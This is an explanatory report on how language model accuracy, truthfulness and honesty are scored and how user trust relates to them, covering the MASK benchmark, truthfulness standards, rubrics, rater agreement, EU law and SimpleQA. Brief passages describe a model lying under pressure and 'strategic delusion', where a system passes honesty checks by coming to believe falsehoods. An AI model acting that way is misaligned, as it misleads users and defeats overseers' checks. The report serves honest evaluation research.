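# Trustworthiness of language model output: how accuracy is scored and whether users' trust follows it

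## What has to be measured: accuracy, truthfulness, honesty and trust

A large language model is a computer program that replies to text with text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products, and people now ask them questions they once took to a search engine or a colleague. The replies are written in the same composed, grammatical prose whether they are right or wrong. Anyone who wants to know how far to trust them therefore has to find out how often they are correct, and whether people rely on them more when they are correct than when they are wrong. Computer scientists have done most of the research on correctness, and psychologists and engineers most of the research on trust. The two groups share several terms, such as "calibration", but do not always mean the same thing by them, so this section defines the terms before any results are given.

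### How a model comes to an answer

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, its *parameters*, and a procedure that uses them to calculate probabilities for what comes next in a text. During *pretraining*, the developer adjusts the parameters until those probabilities fit an enormous body of existing writing. Later training refines the result, often to reduce falsehoods. To answer a question, the program chooses a token (a word or part of a word), adds it to the text, and repeats this until the reply is complete. The information in the reply comes either from the trained parameters or from text in the input, such as the question, a document the user attached, or a page a search tool fetched.

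A model's parameters can hold something that deserves to be called knowledge. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic researchers examined the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, an internal pattern representing "Dallas is in Texas" became active, followed by another representing "the capital of Texas is Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas pattern with the one for California, the output changed to Sacramento, which would not have happened if the model had been repeating a memorised sentence.

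The same researchers also found fluent answers that did not seem to come from any such computation. When asked for the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes described a calculation of which they could find no trace. They found a clearer mechanism in questions about named people. By default, an internal circuit leads this model to decline a question. A familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, suppresses the circuit and the model answers, while an invented name ("Michael Batkin") leaves the circuit active. If the name is familiar but the model's parameters hold nothing else about the person, the name can still suppress the circuit, and the model then makes up a plausible answer. The method captures only a fraction of the computation, and the researchers applied it to short prompts in a model that is now old. Their results are good evidence that the mechanism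 exists but do not show how often it operates.

Fluency is therefore a poor sign that anything was checked. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, but a person's birthday follows no pattern and may appear there once or never. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, as day and month, and only if it knew. On each of three attempts it gave a wrong date in the requested format. They also asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of his doctoral dissertation, and each gave a plausible but wrong title with a year. Those tests were run in May 2025, and a current system with a search tool might look the title up, although retrieving a page does not guarantee that the reply agrees with it.

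*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which people found fluent, well-structured output more trustworthy whether or not it was factually correct.

### One question, five replies

*Accuracy* is the share of answers or claims that agree with the chosen standard of correctness. For the question "What is the capital of Texas?", the standard might be an answer key with the entry "Austin" (the *reference answer*). *Truthfulness* means avoiding asserting falsehoods, whatever the model takes to be true. *Honesty* means asserting only what the model takes to be true, so far as anyone can establish that. A model *abstains* when it declines to answer or replies "I don't know". *Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy. When a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are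 right.

To test honesty, *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives a working definition of what a model "takes to be true". A model's belief is the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood, provided that the answer is consistent with its replies to related questions. For example, a model that believes Austin is the capital of Texas will also give directions to Austin when someone asks the way to the state capital. If the replies are inconsistent, the researchers record no belief. The definition leaves open whether machines believe things as people do.

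| Reply | The model's belief | Accuracy | Truthfulness | Honesty | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Austin." | Austin | Raised | Kept | Kept | Raised: confident and right |
| "Houston." | Houston | Lowered | Lowered | Kept | Lowered: confident and wrong |
| "Houston." | Austin | Lowered | Lowered | Lowered | Lowered: confident and wrong |
| "Probably Austin, but I'm not certain." | Austin, weakly | Raised, if the marker accepts a hedged answer | Kept | Kept | Depends on how often such answers are right |
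| "I don't know." | None | Lowered as a share of all questions, unchanged as a share of those attempted | Kept | Kept | No stated confidence to compare |

The mistaken "Houston" and the dishonest "Houston" are the same word, so a scorer working from the text alone cannot tell them apart. Testing honesty therefore takes more than an answer key, because somebody has to ask the question again under neutral conditions to see what the model answers. This is also why Ren and colleagues apply "accuracy" to the model's belief and not to its reply. They would count the model that dishonestly answers "Houston" as accurate, while an ordinary quiz would mark the answer wrong.

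A hedged reply is the hardest kind to judge on its own. "Probably Austin" is not false, but whether "probably" was the right word depends on how often such replies are correct. If 95 in 100 are correct, the model is underconfident, and if 40 are correct, it is overconfident. Hedging can also leave nothing to mark, as when a model says only that some people regard Austin as the capital. Ren and colleagues class this kind of non-committal wording as giving no clear answer.

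In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) point out that a system that states nothing is trivially truthful and honest. They want developers to raise two probabilities together: that anything the system states is true, and that it would state any given truth if asked. Accuracy over all questions reflects both, but it treats "I don't know" as an error, so a model scored this way does better to guess, as Kalai and colleagues observe. "I don't know" can also be a false statement about the model itself, as when a model that answers "Austin" whenever it is asked without pressure says "I don't know" under pressure. Ren and colleagues, however, record evasion under pressure separately and do not count it as a lie.

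### Hallucination, and the denominator

A *hallucination* is a plausible statement that is false or unsupported by the source it should rely on. A statement can meet only one of these conditions. *The Map of Misbelief (2025)* gives the example of a model that receives a text dating Google's founding to 2001 and answers "1998", which is factually correct but unfaithful to the text. The answer would pass a check of its facts but fail a check of its *grounding*, the support that a supplied or cited document gives to a claim.

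Researchers disagree about what counts as hallucination. Kalai and colleagues define it as a plausible falsehood. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark (a standard set of test questions with a scoring method), separates hallucination from factual error and defines it as inconsistency with the training data or the input. Under that definition, a model that correctly learned an office-holder's name and repeats it after the office has changed hands is out of date but not hallucinating, even though its answer misinforms a user who needs the current name. Kalai and colleagues' broader definition is more useful for judging whether to act on an answer, while the narrower one helps a developer find what went wrong.

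People who agree on what to count may still divide by different totals. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions and answers 60 correctly, answers 20 wrongly and abstains on the other 20. Its accuracy is 60% of all questions or 75% of those it attempted. Its hallucination rate is 20% of all questions, 25% of those it attempted, or 50% of the 40 it did not answer correctly. All of these figures are correct, so a rate is of little use without its denominator.

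### Why truthfulness and honesty are different targets

Evans and colleagues separate three properties of a system by asking what has to match what. For every statement S:

- a *truthful* system satisfies: states(S) ⇒ S is true;
- an *honest* system satisfies: states(S) ⇒ believes(S);
- an *undeluded* system satisfies: believes(S) ⇒ S is true.

A system that is honest and free from delusion is truthful, because it states only what it believes and believes only what is true. Honesty alone is not enough, as the mistaken answer "Houston" shows. Truthfulness does not strictly imply honesty either, since a model that believed the answer was Houston and set out to mislead would reply "Austin", which is true but dishonest. Evans and colleagues think, however, that a system that never stated a falsehood on any subject would almost certainly be honest. In practice they treat truthfulness as a matter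 of degree and call a system truthful if it rarely states falsehoods.

They argue that public standards should aim at truthfulness first. Checking a statement against the world requires no theory of machine belief, whereas a developer could escape an honesty rule by building a system too opaque for anyone to ascribe beliefs to it. Honesty is also hard to judge in large systems with many parts, as it is in a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats what her colleagues know to be false. And honesty rules leave a loophole that they call "strategic delusion". If training rewards both a false statement and passing the honesty check, a system that comes to believe the falsehood gets both rewards. For example, a model trained to believe firmly that Houston is the capital of Texas would pass every honesty test on the question and still misinform everyone who asked it.

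One objection to truthfulness standards is that somebody has to know the truth. Evans and colleagues accept this, so they propose penalising only falsehoods that a system of its time should have recognised as too likely to be false, with institutions to judge disputed cases. Ren and colleagues point out that models give more correct answers as they acquire more knowledge, so a benchmark that counts correct answers and calls the result "honesty" gives a well-informed model credit for something it didn't test. They are right, but truthfulness standards are still useful. A person about to act on an answer needs it to be true, even if the model believes it. A person deciding whether to deploy a system where falsehood might be advantageous needs to know whether it would then say something it believes to be false.

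The label on a score doesn't show what was measured. Ren and colleagues note that in 2023 Anthropic described its honesty evaluations as testing for accurate and factual information, which is accuracy. In the constitution it has since written for Claude, Anthropic uses "truthful" to mean sincerely asserting only what the model believes, which Evans and colleagues would call honest. The word "sincerely" matters because a model that offers "Houston" when a user asks for three wrong options for a geography quiz has not lied. To interpret a published score, a reader needs to know whether the testers compared the model's replies with the world, its replies with its beliefs, or its beliefs with the world.

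### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

*Trust in automation*, a review by Lee and See published in *Human Factors* in 2004, dealt with autopilots and process control rather than chatbots. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a human or mechanical agent will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is exposed to the consequences. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. The review links the two with a model borrowed from Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action if circumstances allow. For example, a student may have found a chatbot accurate on geography, feel that she can count on it, and intend to use its answer, but she relies on it only when she writes "Austin" in her essay.

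People's trust in a system does not always determine whether they use it. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it is more trouble than it is worth. Workload and self-confidence also affect what people do, and someone with a deadline may copy an answer they half disbelieve. So *stated trust*, which is how far people say they trust a system, cannot be used as a measure of reliance, which is whether they adopt, check or reject an answer.

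Lee and See's central idea is that trust can be too high or too low. Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability and leads to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, for example, followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Distrust falls short of the system's capability and leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. Ryser and colleagues, who apply the scheme to language models, prefer the term "undertrust". "Calibration" here refers to the user's trust rather than the model's confidence, and users' trust can be badly calibrated even when the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated.

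Trust should match accuracy on each kind of question, not only on average. Suppose a user expects a chatbot to answer 70 of 100 questions correctly on both state capitals and county boundaries, but it gets 95 right on capitals and 45 on boundaries. Her overall expectation is correct, yet she trusts the chatbot too little on capitals and too much on boundaries. Lee and See would say that her trust lacks *functional specificity* because it reflects the system as a whole and not the particular function in use. They also ask for *resolution*, meaning that large differences in capability should produce similarly large differences in trust. Both are hard to achieve with a system that answers questions on any subject in the same tone.

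*Overreliance* is adopting an answer that is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting one that is right. Neither proves that the user's trust was misplaced. Someone who correctly expects 95 of 100 answers about capitals to be right, and adopts them all, will adopt five wrong ones. Whether that was foolish depends on how much harm an error would do and how much effort checking would take. One participant in Ryser and colleagues' survey of 192 people reported trusting ChatGPT completely where a mistake would not matter and at 70–80% where the answer had to be correct. Users should check more when the stakes are higher, but the chatbot is no less accurate then. Like most people, the participant used "trust" to mean both how accurate they expected the answers to be and how cautious they were in using them.

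### The order of work

Judging whether a user trusts a system too much requires knowing how well it answers the questions that user asks, so researchers generally need to measure accuracy before trust. They first need a standard of correctness, because even "Austin" is right only according to some authority, and most questions have less clear-cut answers. Then somebody scores the replies against that standard. The scorer is often another language model, called a *grader model*, which makes errors of its own, so its scores need checking before anyone builds on them. Researchers can then measure reliance by recording which answers people adopt, check or reject. Comparing reliance with accuracy comes last because it requires knowing both whether each answer was right and what the person did with it.

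## Deciding what counts as a correct answer

In everyday terms, an answer is correct if it agrees with the real world. Someone marking a thousand answers can't check each one against the world, so they compare the answers with an answer key, a reference book or the opinion of three pharmacists, for example. Regulators would face the same difficulty. Under the standard that Evans and colleagues propose, someone would have to decide what probability of being false is too high.

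Substituting an answer key for the truth makes marking possible, but a model can lose marks for correct answers if the key contains mistakes, or gain them for outdated answers if the facts have changed since the key was written. A reply can also match the key exactly and leave out something the user needed to know. A score of 90% therefore means that 90% of the answers agreed with a particular authority, and readers need to know which authority to interpret the score.

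In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) criticize developers for reducing truth to agreement with the "ground truth" of a model's training data, where a claim gains weight through repetition. An answer key based on the most common answers on the web would have the same fault, because a popular mistake would count as correct.

### Five possible authorities

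| Authority | What the marker does | Applied to a question about a drug dose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | Compares the reply with one recorded answer | Looks for "4 grams" | Rejects replies that are right for another patient or country |
| Named document | Looks for support in a particular text | Opens the leaflet in the box | Inherits the document's errors and gaps |
| Expert panel | Asks several qualified people | Consults three pharmacists | Is expensive, and experts may disagree or share a mistake |
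| Professional code | Compares the reply with the conduct expected of a profession | Checks whether the reply asked who the drug was for | May not settle whether the figure is right |
| Legal duty | Asks whether a person or company met an obligation | Checks whether a seller misled a customer | Covers only certain speakers and certain harms |

Marking against reference answers or named documents is cheap, and other people can repeat it. These methods suit factual questions, such as what the capital of Texas is. Panels are better for questions that require judgement. Testers often combine the methods by having experts write the reference answers from a document.

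Codes and legal duties govern conduct, so an answer can breach them without containing a false statement. Wachter and colleagues cite a UNESCO recommendation that researchers speaking publicly outside their field should avoid misleading people about their expertise. A physicist who spoke like a doctor when advising on a dose would fall short of it, even if the dose were right. Advertisers in the European Union have a limited legal duty to describe products accurately, whether a person or a language model wrote the copy. Audits of answers about news, health, law and finance borrow from such codes.

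### One dose, several correct answers

"What is the maximum daily dose of paracetamol?" looks as simple as a question about a capital city. Suppose that the leaflet in a box of 500-milligram tablets sets a limit of 4 grams in 24 hours for a healthy adult, and that a tester enters "4 grams" in the key. (Anyone actually taking the drug should go by their own packet or ask a pharmacist.)

The *country* matters because regulators and manufacturers set limits separately. If the leaflet in another country gives a limit of 3 grams, a reply of "3 grams" is correct there but wrong by the tester's key. An American may also know the drug only as acetaminophen, and a marker who searches replies for "paracetamol" would miss a correct answer that uses the American name.

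The *patient* matters more. A child's limit depends on age or weight, and a doctor may set a lower limit for an adult who is very light or has liver disease. "4 grams" is a dangerous answer to give a parent asking about a six-year-old, even though it matches the answer key.

The correct answer can also change over time. If the manufacturer lowers its limit in March, a model trained on earlier text will keep giving the old figure. Unless someone has revised the answer key, that figure will still count as correct and the model's score will stay high.

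Markers also need a rule for *precision*. "4,000 milligrams" is the same answer as "4 grams", and most markers would accept "about 4 grams". "Eight tablets" is right for 500-milligram tablets but twice the limit for 1-gram tablets. Replies of 3.5 and 4.5 grams are equally far from the key, but a person who follows the lower figure gets less pain relief, while one who follows the higher figure exceeds the limit.

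Finally, a reply may give the daily limit of 4 grams but leave out a warning about dangers the figure doesn't show. A reader could stay within the limit but take all 4 grams at once, ignoring the gap between doses. Another could unknowingly exceed the limit by taking 4 grams in tablets and more in a cold remedy.

A tester can remove most of these difficulties by asking a narrower question: "According to the January 2026 leaflet for these tablets, how much may a healthy adult take in 24 hours?" That question has one answer, but hardly anybody would type it. Real users leave out their country, their weight and the other medicines they take, and a good pharmacist would respond by asking who the medicine was for. If a chatbot responded the same way, a marker with a one-line key would record that it gave no answer. A high score on narrow questions therefore shows that a model can report the leaflet,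 but it is weak evidence that the model can recognize when a question leaves out necessary information.

### Disputed questions and misleading truths

Some questions have no settled answer to put in an answer key. Evans and colleagues give the example of whether minimum wages affect unemployment, where informed people confidently contradict each other without making obvious errors. For such questions, they suggest judging how confidently the reply takes a side. "Having a high minimum wage does not reduce employment" would fail, but the same view would pass if the reply added that many people read the evidence differently. A model could also say that the Earth seems flat to it, provided it added that almost every scientist disagrees.

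A statement can give a probability and still be confident in their sense. A system that claimed to have considered all the evidence and put the probability that God exists at exactly 72% would be expressing great confidence, because its claim would imply that nobody needs to look further.

Markers could apply this by asking whether an answer reports the disagreement instead of whether it is right. They would first have to decide which disagreements count, or answers would have to include every fringe view. Evans and colleagues treat a question as settled if it is uncontroversial among the vast majority of people who investigate it thoroughly. That is sensible, though people can still disagree about who has been thorough. They also recognize that developers might protect themselves by attaching caveats to everything, but expect users to find this too irritating to tolerate. They may be right,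 but customers do tolerate long terms of service from companies.

Even on a disputed subject, many smaller questions have checkable answers. For example, if a model reports what surveys of economists have found about minimum wages, a grader can check the report against the surveys.

To score an ambiguous statement, Evans and colleagues would rate the accuracy of each reading from 0 to 1 and weight each rating by how likely a listener is to understand the statement that way. For example, "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" refers to height and false if it refers to volume. If nine listeners in ten think of height, the statement scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

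True but misleading statements are the hardest to mark. "Healthy adults can take 4 grams a day" agrees with the leaflet, yet it could harm a reader who has just mentioned his liver disease and assumes the statement applies to him. Evans and colleagues would like systems to avoid such statements but think "misleading" is too vague to enforce, so their standard covers only falsehoods. They rely on follow-up questions to expose misleading statements. For example, a user might ask the system whether spending a day researching the subject elsewhere would change his view much. A misleading system would then have to admit the problem or state a plain falsehood. This works only if users are suspicious enough to ask. In a test, the tester can list the omissions that would mislead beforehand and check each reply for them.

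### From an authority to a mark

The work of building a standard comes down to five steps:

1. *Name the authority.* For the dose question this might be the leaflet, with a panel of pharmacists for whatever the leaflet does not cover.
2. *Fix the date and place.* Put them in the question or record them beside the key, and check the key again when the leaflet changes.
3. *Decide which errors matter.* An overdose matters more than a rounded figure.
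4. *Write yes-or-no criteria.* Two markers can disagree endlessly over whether an answer is "good", but less easily over whether it mentions other medicines.
5. *Have two people mark a sample separately* before anybody marks the rest.

For the third step, Evans and colleagues offer a formula for a claim's degree of falsity, (1 − accuracy)^*a*, where accuracy runs from 0 to 1 and a larger *a* puts more weight on severe falsehoods. With *a* = 1, two half-truths (accuracy 0.5) count as much as one outright falsehood. With *a* = 3, each half-truth counts 0.5³ = 0.125, so it takes eight to equal one outright falsehood. The formula measures how far a claim is from the truth, not how dangerous it is. Claims of 3.5 and 4.5 grams would get the same score if the evaluators gave them the same accuracy, so a tester who cares about harm has to write the difference into the criteria.

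A list of such criteria is called a *rubric*. A rubric for the dose question might have four criteria: the reply (A) gives a limit of 4 grams a day or its equivalent, (B) gives no higher limit, (C) restricts the figure to healthy adults, and (D) tells the reader to count paracetamol in other medicines.

| Reply | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "4 grams." | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "Eight 500 mg tablets for a healthy adult, counting any paracetamol in cold remedies." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
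| "5 grams for a healthy adult, counting any paracetamol in cold remedies." | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The first and third replies each meet two of the four criteria, but only the third tells a healthy adult to exceed the limit. A tester who just added up the marks would rate them equally. Making criterion B compulsory fixes this, because any reply that doesn't meet it then fails outright.

The fifth step shows whether the criteria mean the same thing to different people. Suppose that two raters each mark the same 100 answers as pass or fail:

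| | Second rater passes | Second rater fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater passes | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| First rater fails | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 answers. That sounds reassuring, but two people who passed 80% of answers at random would also agree quite often. They would both pass an answer 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both fail it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, which makes 68% agreement by chance. *Cohen's kappa*, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, is the share of the remaining agreement that the raters achieved:

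κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The raters here had a kappa of little more than a third. Both would report that the model passed 80% of the time, so their totals would not show that they failed different answers. The second rater failed only 10 of the 20 answers that the first failed. Anyone using these marks to find the model's mistakes would get a different list from each rater.

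Kappa depends on the mix of answers as well as on the raters. If they had both passed 40 answers, both failed 40 and disagreed on the other 20, they would still have agreed on 80%, but chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.6. Comparing kappas from tests with very different pass rates is therefore risky. A sample of 100 is also small, which makes the estimate imprecise. The standard error of the 0.375 is about 0.125 by the usual approximation, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.13 to 0.62.

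When kappa is low, it is worth reading the 20 disputed answers before blaming the raters. If the first rater accepted "adults" and the second required "healthy adults", criterion C needs rewording, and the raters should then mark a fresh sample. A high kappa does not show that the marks are right, since two people working from the same faulty leaflet can agree perfectly. A later section covers the errors that appear when a grader model does the marking.

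### Negligent falsehoods, and who would judge them

A tester can choose an authority to suit the test, but a public standard for AI systems needs one that developers, users and courts would all accept. Evans and colleagues propose that systems should avoid *negligent falsehoods*, which an evaluator would identify in two stages.

The evaluator first judges whether the statement was unacceptably likely to be false, based on everything now known, including facts that came out after the system made it. The acceptable likelihood of falsehood depends on the context and tone. A statement that is more than 50% likely to be true may still be unacceptable if the system presented it as certain.

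In the second stage, the evaluator asks whether an AI system could have recognised the problem at the time. The system's reasons for making the statement do not matter. Its own ability does not matter either, because otherwise companies could escape blame by releasing weak systems. The evaluator might compare the statement with what similar systems say in the same situation. Evans and colleagues imagine a sales system claiming that its hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one kind, UVB. If nearly every other sales system would have described the hats more truthfully or admitted ignorance, the claim was negligent.

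Alternatively, human evaluators and a set of benchmark AI systems could each score a statement's accuracy, and the statement would count as negligent only if both scores fell below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a chatbot says that the dose limit is 4 grams, a week after the manufacturer lowered it to 3. The human evaluators, who know of the change, score the statement 0.1. If the benchmark systems had no access to information about the change and score it 0.9, the statement is wrong but not negligent. A year later, the benchmark systems should have that information and score the same statement below 0.5, which would make it negligent.

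Two kinds of institution would do this work. *Certifiers* would test a system before release, and *adjudicators* would rule on statements challenged afterwards. Cheap software could screen most complaints and pass the doubtful ones to panels of experts or juries. The standard is stricter than the one the law usually applies to people, since laws against falsehood often require an intention to deceive or proof of harm. Evans and colleagues defend the stricter standard by arguing that it is unclear how to ascribe intentions to an AI system, and that checking a statement is usually cheaper than tracing the damage it did.

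Such a body could be wrong, or could fall into the hands of people who want it to be wrong. Evans and colleagues raise this objection themselves and mention the Ministry of Truth in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They describe how a government might appoint sympathetic judges, who rule a contested claim false and set a precedent that later rulings follow. If the adjudicators also use AI systems that earlier adjudicators approved, the error could last a long time.

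They suggest several safeguards. Systems should be free to state almost any view with a suitable caveat, even a view the adjudicators would probably reject. Rulings should rest on evidence and stay open to revision. Several adjudicating bodies, or a decentralised one modelled on Wikipedia, would be harder for a single party to control, although having several makes it more likely that someone captures at least one.

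These safeguards would protect dissent better than accuracy, because a captured body could not easily suppress an opinion stated with caveats but could still excuse a confident falsehood that suited whoever controlled it. The danger also varies by topic, since few governments care what paracetamol limit a leaflet gives, while many care about casualty figures or election results. Evaluators also need to understand important topics at least as well as the systems they judge. This has become harder since 2021, when human experts could still outperform AI on almost every question.

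### Careless speech and a duty to tell the truth

Wachter and colleagues, writing as lawyers, worry less about flagrant falsehoods than about small ones. They define *careless speech* as text that a model produces in reply to a factual prompt, that a reader would reasonably take as authoritative, and that has at least one of several defects. It may contain a factual error, leave out vital context, draw on a single school of thought where there are several, give no sign of uncertainty, or cite either no sources or sources that do not support the claim. On this definition, the answer "4 grams" is careless if it gives no reference and does not say who the figure applies to, even though it matches the answer key.

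The definition covers the true but misleading statements that Evans and colleagues leave to follow-up questions. But it would be hard to grade answers with, and Wachter and colleagues concede that observers can justifiably disagree about whether an output is careless. Before using it as a standard, a tester would have to turn each defect into yes-or-no criteria and check how well raters agree.

A search of European Union law found no general duty to tell the truth. Journalists, advertisers, researchers and archives have limited duties, which rarely extend to private companies in other fields. The European Court of Human Rights has declined to arbitrate historical fact, with exceptions such as Holocaust denial.

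The most promising precedent they found is a German case. The chairman of a food-supplement company sued Google because its autocomplete function suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" when people typed his name. He lost twice, but in 2013 the Federal Court of Justice found that the suggestions infringed his personality rights. The court reasoned that users expect the suggestions to bear some relation to the name, and that Google itself had produced them. But the ruling is narrow. Google had to act only after somebody told it of the infringement, and the case depended on damage to one man's reputation, which a slightly wrong account of a drug or a battle does not cause.

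Wachter and colleagues therefore propose a new duty on the providers of language models to minimise careless speech. Providers would have to align their models with ground truth, draw on diverse and representative sources, report publicly on how they did so, and involve the public in contentious cases. No single public or private body would be the sole arbiter of truth, which partly answers the worry about capture. But the duty gives less guidance to someone marking answers, because it mostly concerns how a provider arrives at them. Diverse sources are valuable in history or philosophy, but for a dose limit, one current leaflet is better than twenty sources of various ages.

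### What European law requires in late 2026

The European Union already has two laws that mention accuracy, and neither sets a number.

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those used in criminal justice and employment, to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The European Commission's *Article 15* summary adds that providers must state the accuracy levels and the metrics they used in the instructions for use. The Act relies on the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, and the appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* guide notes that the Act does not clearly define the terms.

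*Article 15*, a compliance guide by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, treats whether a provider has documented its system's accuracy, error rates and limits as a yes-or-no question, while deciding whether the accuracy thresholds suit the system's intended use requires judging the context. A provider could report 85% and pass the first check, but somebody would still have to decide what the 85% should measure and whether it was enough.

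These duties are not yet binding, because lawmakers have postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems under Annex I. Even then, they will not cover an ordinary chatbot by default. Wachter and colleagues read the high-risk rules as applying to language models only when someone uses them in a high-risk setting, and they find no duty to produce truthful output in the separate rules for general-purpose models. The Act also requires that users know they are dealing with a chatbot, but this disclosure does not indicate whether its answers are right.

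The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, is already in force, but its accuracy principle covers only personal data. It could apply to a chatbot's statement about someone's birthday, but not to one about paracetamol. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, set up a taskforce on ChatGPT in April 2023. According to the EDPB (2024), OpenAI had no establishment in the EU until February 2024, so the usual cooperation procedure could not apply and the regulators had to coordinate their national cases.

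The taskforce published interim findings in May 2024. It predicted that users would take ChatGPT's output as factually accurate whether or not it was, according to ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can't be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*. The law firm William Fry notes that the taskforce accepted that OpenAI processes data to train a model and not to supply accurate facts, but still wanted the company to inform users properly that the output is probabilistic. But the taskforce also concluded that OpenAI's transparency measures "are not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in Reuters' *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards* (2024).

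The taskforce criticized without setting a minimum accuracy score, and a percentage would fit the GDPR badly. The regulation also requires companies to rectify false data about people, as TechRadar's *EU ChatGPT Taskforce* explains. A woman whose birthday a chatbot gets wrong can object to that error even if the model gets 99% of other birthdays right.

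## Scoring short factual answers

A date of birth is one of the easiest answers to mark, because only one date is right, it never changes, and a record confirms it. Tests of short factual answers consist almost entirely of questions like this, so testers can mark thousands of replies with little effort. They write questions with one stable answer each, have other people verify them, and put them to the model with its search tool on or off. Then they grade each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

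### Writing and verifying the questions

OpenAI released the best-known test of this kind, SimpleQA, in October 2024. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules for the paid writers of the test's 4,326 questions. Each question needed a single answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" has two, Chicago and a law firm, so a writer had to ask which city or which company. The answer also had to stay the same over time, so a question about a television character's partner had to name the season. Writers linked to a web page supporting each answer.

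The questions also had to be hard. Each writer saw replies from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept a question only if at least one reply was wrong.

A second person then answered every question without seeing the first person's answer. The researchers kept a question only if the two answers matched and the supporting pages came from at least two websites. As a final check, a third person answered 1,000 of the remaining questions, and the grader model marked 56 of those answers wrong. The researchers read all 56 and attributed 15 to mistakes by the grader, 13 to mistakes by the third person, and 28 to faulty questions, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying by road or by air. Wei and colleagues therefore estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA, or roughly 130 questions, is faulty.

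### Three grades and three formulas

OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) illustrates the grades with a question about which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina in the 2022 World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst.

| Reply | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Wout Weghorst" | Correct | Contains the reference answer and contradicts nothing in it |
| "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" | Incorrect | Adds a wrong name, which would count against it even with a hedge |
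| "I don't know the answer to that question" | Not attempted | Neither gives the reference answer nor contradicts it |

A ChatGPT model did the grading. When the researchers read 300 graded replies, 100 from each grade, they disagreed with it twice.

Let *c* be the number of correct replies, *i* the number of incorrect ones and *n* the number not attempted. Then:

- accuracy = c / (c + i + n)
- accuracy when attempted = c / (c + i)
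- F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

*F*, often written F1, is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies (twice their product divided by their sum). It lies closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average does, so a model can't get a high F by answering only a few easy questions and declining the rest.

Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and 300 incorrectly, and does not attempt the other 100. Its accuracy is 600/1,000 = 60%, its accuracy when attempted is 600/900 = 66.7%, and its F is 1,200/1,900 = 0.63. The usual 95% interval for an accuracy *p* on *N* questions is

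p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N) = 0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40/1,000) = 0.60 ± 0.03

or about 57% to 63%. With only 100 questions the margin would be nearly 10 points. The interval allows for luck in which questions the testers happened to choose, but not for mistakes in the answer key.

F, like plain accuracy, can reward guessing. Wei and colleagues warn that it does so whenever the model is more than 50% sure, and for most models the threshold is lower. Replacing an "I don't know" with a guess that has probability *p* of being right adds 2*p*, on average, to the top of the fraction and 1 to the bottom, so guessing raises F whenever *p* is greater than F/2. For the model in the example, the threshold is 32%. If it guessed on its 100 unattempted questions and got 40 right, its accuracy would rise to 64% and its F to 0.64, but it would give 60 more wrong answers and its accuracy when attempted would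 fall to 64%. Testers who want to discourage guessing can deduct marks for wrong answers, which the next section covers.

### What SimpleQA Verified corrected

SimpleQA had other faults besides its 3% of bad questions. In *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google describe how they cut the set to 1,000 questions.

*Duplicates* were common. The original set had 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded, probably because writers had found an easy way to produce hard questions. A model that happened to be accurate on this subject would get credit 119 times for what is nearly one piece of knowledge. Duplicates also make the interval above too narrow, because the formula treats every question as separate evidence. Haas and colleagues removed questions that shared a source page, and then those whose wording or meaning was too similar, which left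 2,664.

They dropped another 809, whether or not the answers were right, because the publishers of the source pages restrict how AI companies may use their sites.

The next problem was *topic bias*. Too many of the questions were about science and technology, and nearly a third of the answers were dates, so a model that was bad at dates would have looked bad at facts in general. Balancing the topics and answer types reduced the set to 1,218 questions.

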